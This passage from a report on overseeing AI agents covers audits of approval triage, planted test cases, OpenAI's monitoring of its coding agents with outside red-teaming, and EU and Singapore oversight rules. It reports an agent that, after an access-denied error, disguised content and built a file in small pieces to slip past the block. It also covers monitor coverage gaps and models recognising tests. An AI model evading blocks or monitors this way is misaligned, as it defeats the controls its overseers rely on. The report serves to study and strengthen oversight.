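The 213 audits of mild actions are still necessary. If a severity rater mistakes a public repository for a private one, the misrated action ends up in the low-severity group, and only an audit of that group can find the error. Because the recorded rating may be wrong, auditors should rate severity themselves before they see it.

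### Planting test cases

Random audits rarely find severe mistakes because they are rare. Auditors solve this by planting harmful actions for which they already know the right answer.

Airports have long done this with threat image projection. While an officer screens luggage, the software occasionally inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A message tells the officer that the threat was artificial if they report it, and the system reports a miss if they let it through. Supervisors get a detection rate for each officer, which ordinary screening cannot provide because real bombs almost never appear.

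This works better as a measurement than as a way to improve screening, because inserted targets brought only limited gains in the search studies described earlier. But an officer who detects 80 of 100 planted threats has a true detection rate of roughly 72% to 88%, which is too wide a range to rank colleagues who differ by a few points. The test also covers only the threats in the image library, and officers may learn to spot images that look pasted in.

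For agents, an organisation should show planted dangerous requests directly to reviewers, as Anthropic did with its testers, to measure how many they catch. It should also run planted dangerous actions through the triage system to measure how many reach a reviewer. If triage sends 20% of harmful actions to people who catch half of them, people stop only 10% of harmful actions, even though a test of the reviewers alone would give a catch rate of 50%.

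The second test can be run without putting anything at risk. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Claude Code's auto mode, and an organisation can do the same with its own logs. It could take a session in which the user asked the agent to drop a table, change the instruction to "check whether anyone uses this table", and see whether triage now flags the drop for approval.

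Planted cases resemble mistakes that someone has already imagined, so they cannot replace random audits. Bengio and colleagues call for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A model acting as a reviewer may also recognise a test, so the same concern applies here.

### Comparing reviewers

IMDA recommends tracking how often each person rejects or changes agents' actions and how long they take to respond, and looking for people with unusual patterns. Response time is useful, as the 1.2-second claim denials at Cigna showed. Rejection rates are harder to interpret. If nine reviewers refuse 1% of requests and the tenth refuses 6%, the tenth may be refusing at random or may be the only one reading them. Planted cases with known answers can show which explanation is right.

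Giving two people the same actions separately also helps to estimate how many harmful ones both of them missed. If the first person finds $n_1$ harmful actions, the second finds $n_2$ and they have $m$ in common, and if their mistakes are unrelated, the total is about

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists use this method to count fish by catching, marking and recatching them. Anthropic's experiment provides a test of the method because the true number of dangerous commands was known. The testers caught 143, auto mode caught 937, and 137 were in both groups. The formula gives 978, about 7% below the real total of 1,053, because the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same commands. Two reviewers with the same training, or two copies of one model, would probably have more misses in common and produce a larger underestimate.

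### Watching for one score that copies the other

Severity and review-need ratings can gradually come to measure the same thing. IMDA advises including an action's risk in the approval request. If reviewers refuse more often when they see "high risk", and the organisation then trains its review-need model on their refusals, the model learns to predict severity. The reverse can happen if somebody lowers the severity rating for a type of action because people always approve it.

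Comparing the two ratings over time can reveal this. Suppose a system rates 10,000 actions in January and another 10,000 in June:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| High severity | 500 | 500 |
| High review need | 600 | 600 |
| High on both | 150 | 480 |
| Correlation between the ratings | 0.23 | 0.87 |

The totals are unchanged, so a dashboard showing how many actions reach people would look normal. But the number of severe actions that ran without human review fell from 350 in January to 20 in June, and the number of milder actions sent to people fell from 450 to 120. The organisation would now get much the same result from a severity cut-off, but it is still producing two ratings.

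Severity and review-need ratings should correlate somewhat, because severity is one of the factors in review need. The correlation can also rise for a good reason, such as agents starting on work that is both dangerous and unfamiliar. To rule that out, the organisation can keep a fixed set of cases where the two ratings should differ, such as dropping a table the user named (severe, but clearly requested) or sending a lunch message to one of two people called Sam (minor, but ambiguous). It should rerun these cases after every change to the model, the tools or the instructions. If the table case starts going to a person and the message case stops, the review-need rating has probably become a copy of severity.

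### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use is a large-scale example of review after the fact. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes the system as OpenAI presented it in March. The model GPT-5.4 Thinking read each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end. It gave suspicious sessions a category and a severity level, and sent the more serious ones to people.

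Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's tests, and no real session triggered an alert at the highest level. If the total was 20 million, people received about one session in 20,000.

The top level was meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues its own hidden aims. This scale seems to measure how worrying the agent's conduct is, which differs from how much harm an action could do. A well-meaning agent that deletes a customer database may do more damage than a scheming agent whose plan fails.

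The monitor raised no top-level alerts, but its miss rate is unknown. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure misses in ordinary traffic. It did say that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but employees tend to notice conspicuous incidents, which would also be the easiest for a monitor to detect. The number of reports also matters. If there were ten, the monitor could have flagged them all and still have a miss rate of about one in four.

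A random audit of the unflagged sessions would be more informative. But even if auditors checked 3,000 of the 20 million and found no problems, up to 20,000 problem sessions could remain, which is 20 times the number of moderate alerts.

The alerts were still useful. After an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried to get around the block by disguising suspicious content and building a file in small pieces, so that no single step looked wrong. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made such incidents rarer but did not end them. Reading whole sessions reveals this pattern, whereas an approval prompt for each step would have shown people only the harmless-looking pieces.

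Review after the fact also changes the value of a person's time. If $\rho$ is the share of the loss that someone can still prevent when the review happens, and reviewers never reverse a good action, the value is

$$V_{\text{after}} = p\,d\,\rho\,L - c$$

The cost $c$ is lower than for an approval prompt because no agent waits, and $d$ may be higher because the reviewer can see what happened. But $\rho$ varies widely. If a wrong price list loses \$1,000 an hour over a ten-hour day, fixing it after one hour prevents 90% of the loss. If an agent publishes a password, an attacker may have copied it before the session ends.

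The monitor's coverage is a separate question from its accuracy. In March, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its coding traffic was unmonitored. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an outside check of the system as it stood on 21 July. One employee from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions. They found several new vulnerabilities.

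Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that monitoring covers roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. This may not directly conflict with OpenAI's figure, which was for coding agents in March, while METR's was for internal agents in general several months later. The difference still matters to anyone relying on the monitor, because if it covers 85% of traffic and catches 90% of the problems there, it catches about 77% overall. OpenAI says it has since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

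OpenAI was already expanding the system. By the end of October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four automated layers before the human response. The first uses activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. The next three are a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. If each layer passes on only what it flags as suspicious, and each keeps 90% of the real problems, about 66% reach a person. Testing any one layer alone would therefore overstate the share of real problems that reach a person.

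OpenAI now also evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. The audits can fill the gap it acknowledged in March if they include sessions the monitor did not flag. They also have to continue as models change. OpenAI has extended the monitoring to outside use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, and reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a miss rate measured on Sol may be too low for Astra.

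### What the law requires of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants (Annex III), and others because they are part of products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts (Annex I). An ordinary coding agent would usually be in neither group.

Approval prompts do not take a system out of the high-risk class. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's classification because it doesn't change what the system is for. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the May 2026 guidelines are not strictly binding but will influence regulators.

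The oversight duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The institute's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as part of the background.

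Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, to a degree that suits its risks, autonomy and context. They must be able to understand its limitations, monitor it, guard against relying on it too much, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) adds that the organisation using the system must choose people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a tired employee who approves everything would not qualify.

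These general rules do not require a person to approve each action, and they do not say whether software may decide when to ask. A much stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Software that decided not to ask would break that rule. The drafters required individual confirmation only for these systems, so the natural reading is that automated triage is allowed for other high-risk systems.

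Triage can't be the only oversight, because Article 14 assigns oversight to people. They need to be able to inspect the decisions not to ask for human review, change the rules behind those decisions and stop the agent. They also need to understand the system's limitations, and it is hard to claim they do if nobody knows whether triage misses 4% of harmful actions or 80%. A random audit is therefore useful evidence of compliance as well as a safety measure, although regulators may eventually ask for more.

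Singapore has a governance framework for AI agents, which IMDA updated in June 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital development ministry (MDDI), presents it as guidance. Under the framework, organisations should define checkpoints that require human approval. The suggested checkpoints cover high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by users. Examples of irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications.

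The framework offers those examples as possibilities. Taken literally, they would send every email to a person, and the framework states that continuous human oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. It also includes an arrangement in which the agent acts without approval and people may audit its actions afterwards. An automated decision not to ask can therefore fit the framework for routine actions. For a severe or irreversible action, an organisation would need to explain why it set no checkpoint, or why the user's original instruction already counted as approval.

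In one of IMDA's case studies, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy lets users permanently approve a command, such as one that fetches documentation from a website. If a later command looks similar but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the user for new approval, so that a person judges the part the earlier permission didn't cover.

IMDA also recommends refusing actions by default when the approval process fails, for example when no supervisor can be reached or no policy covers a new kind of action. The log should record the reason, such as "no reviewer available", so that an auditor doesn't mistake the refusal for a judgement that the action was harmful.
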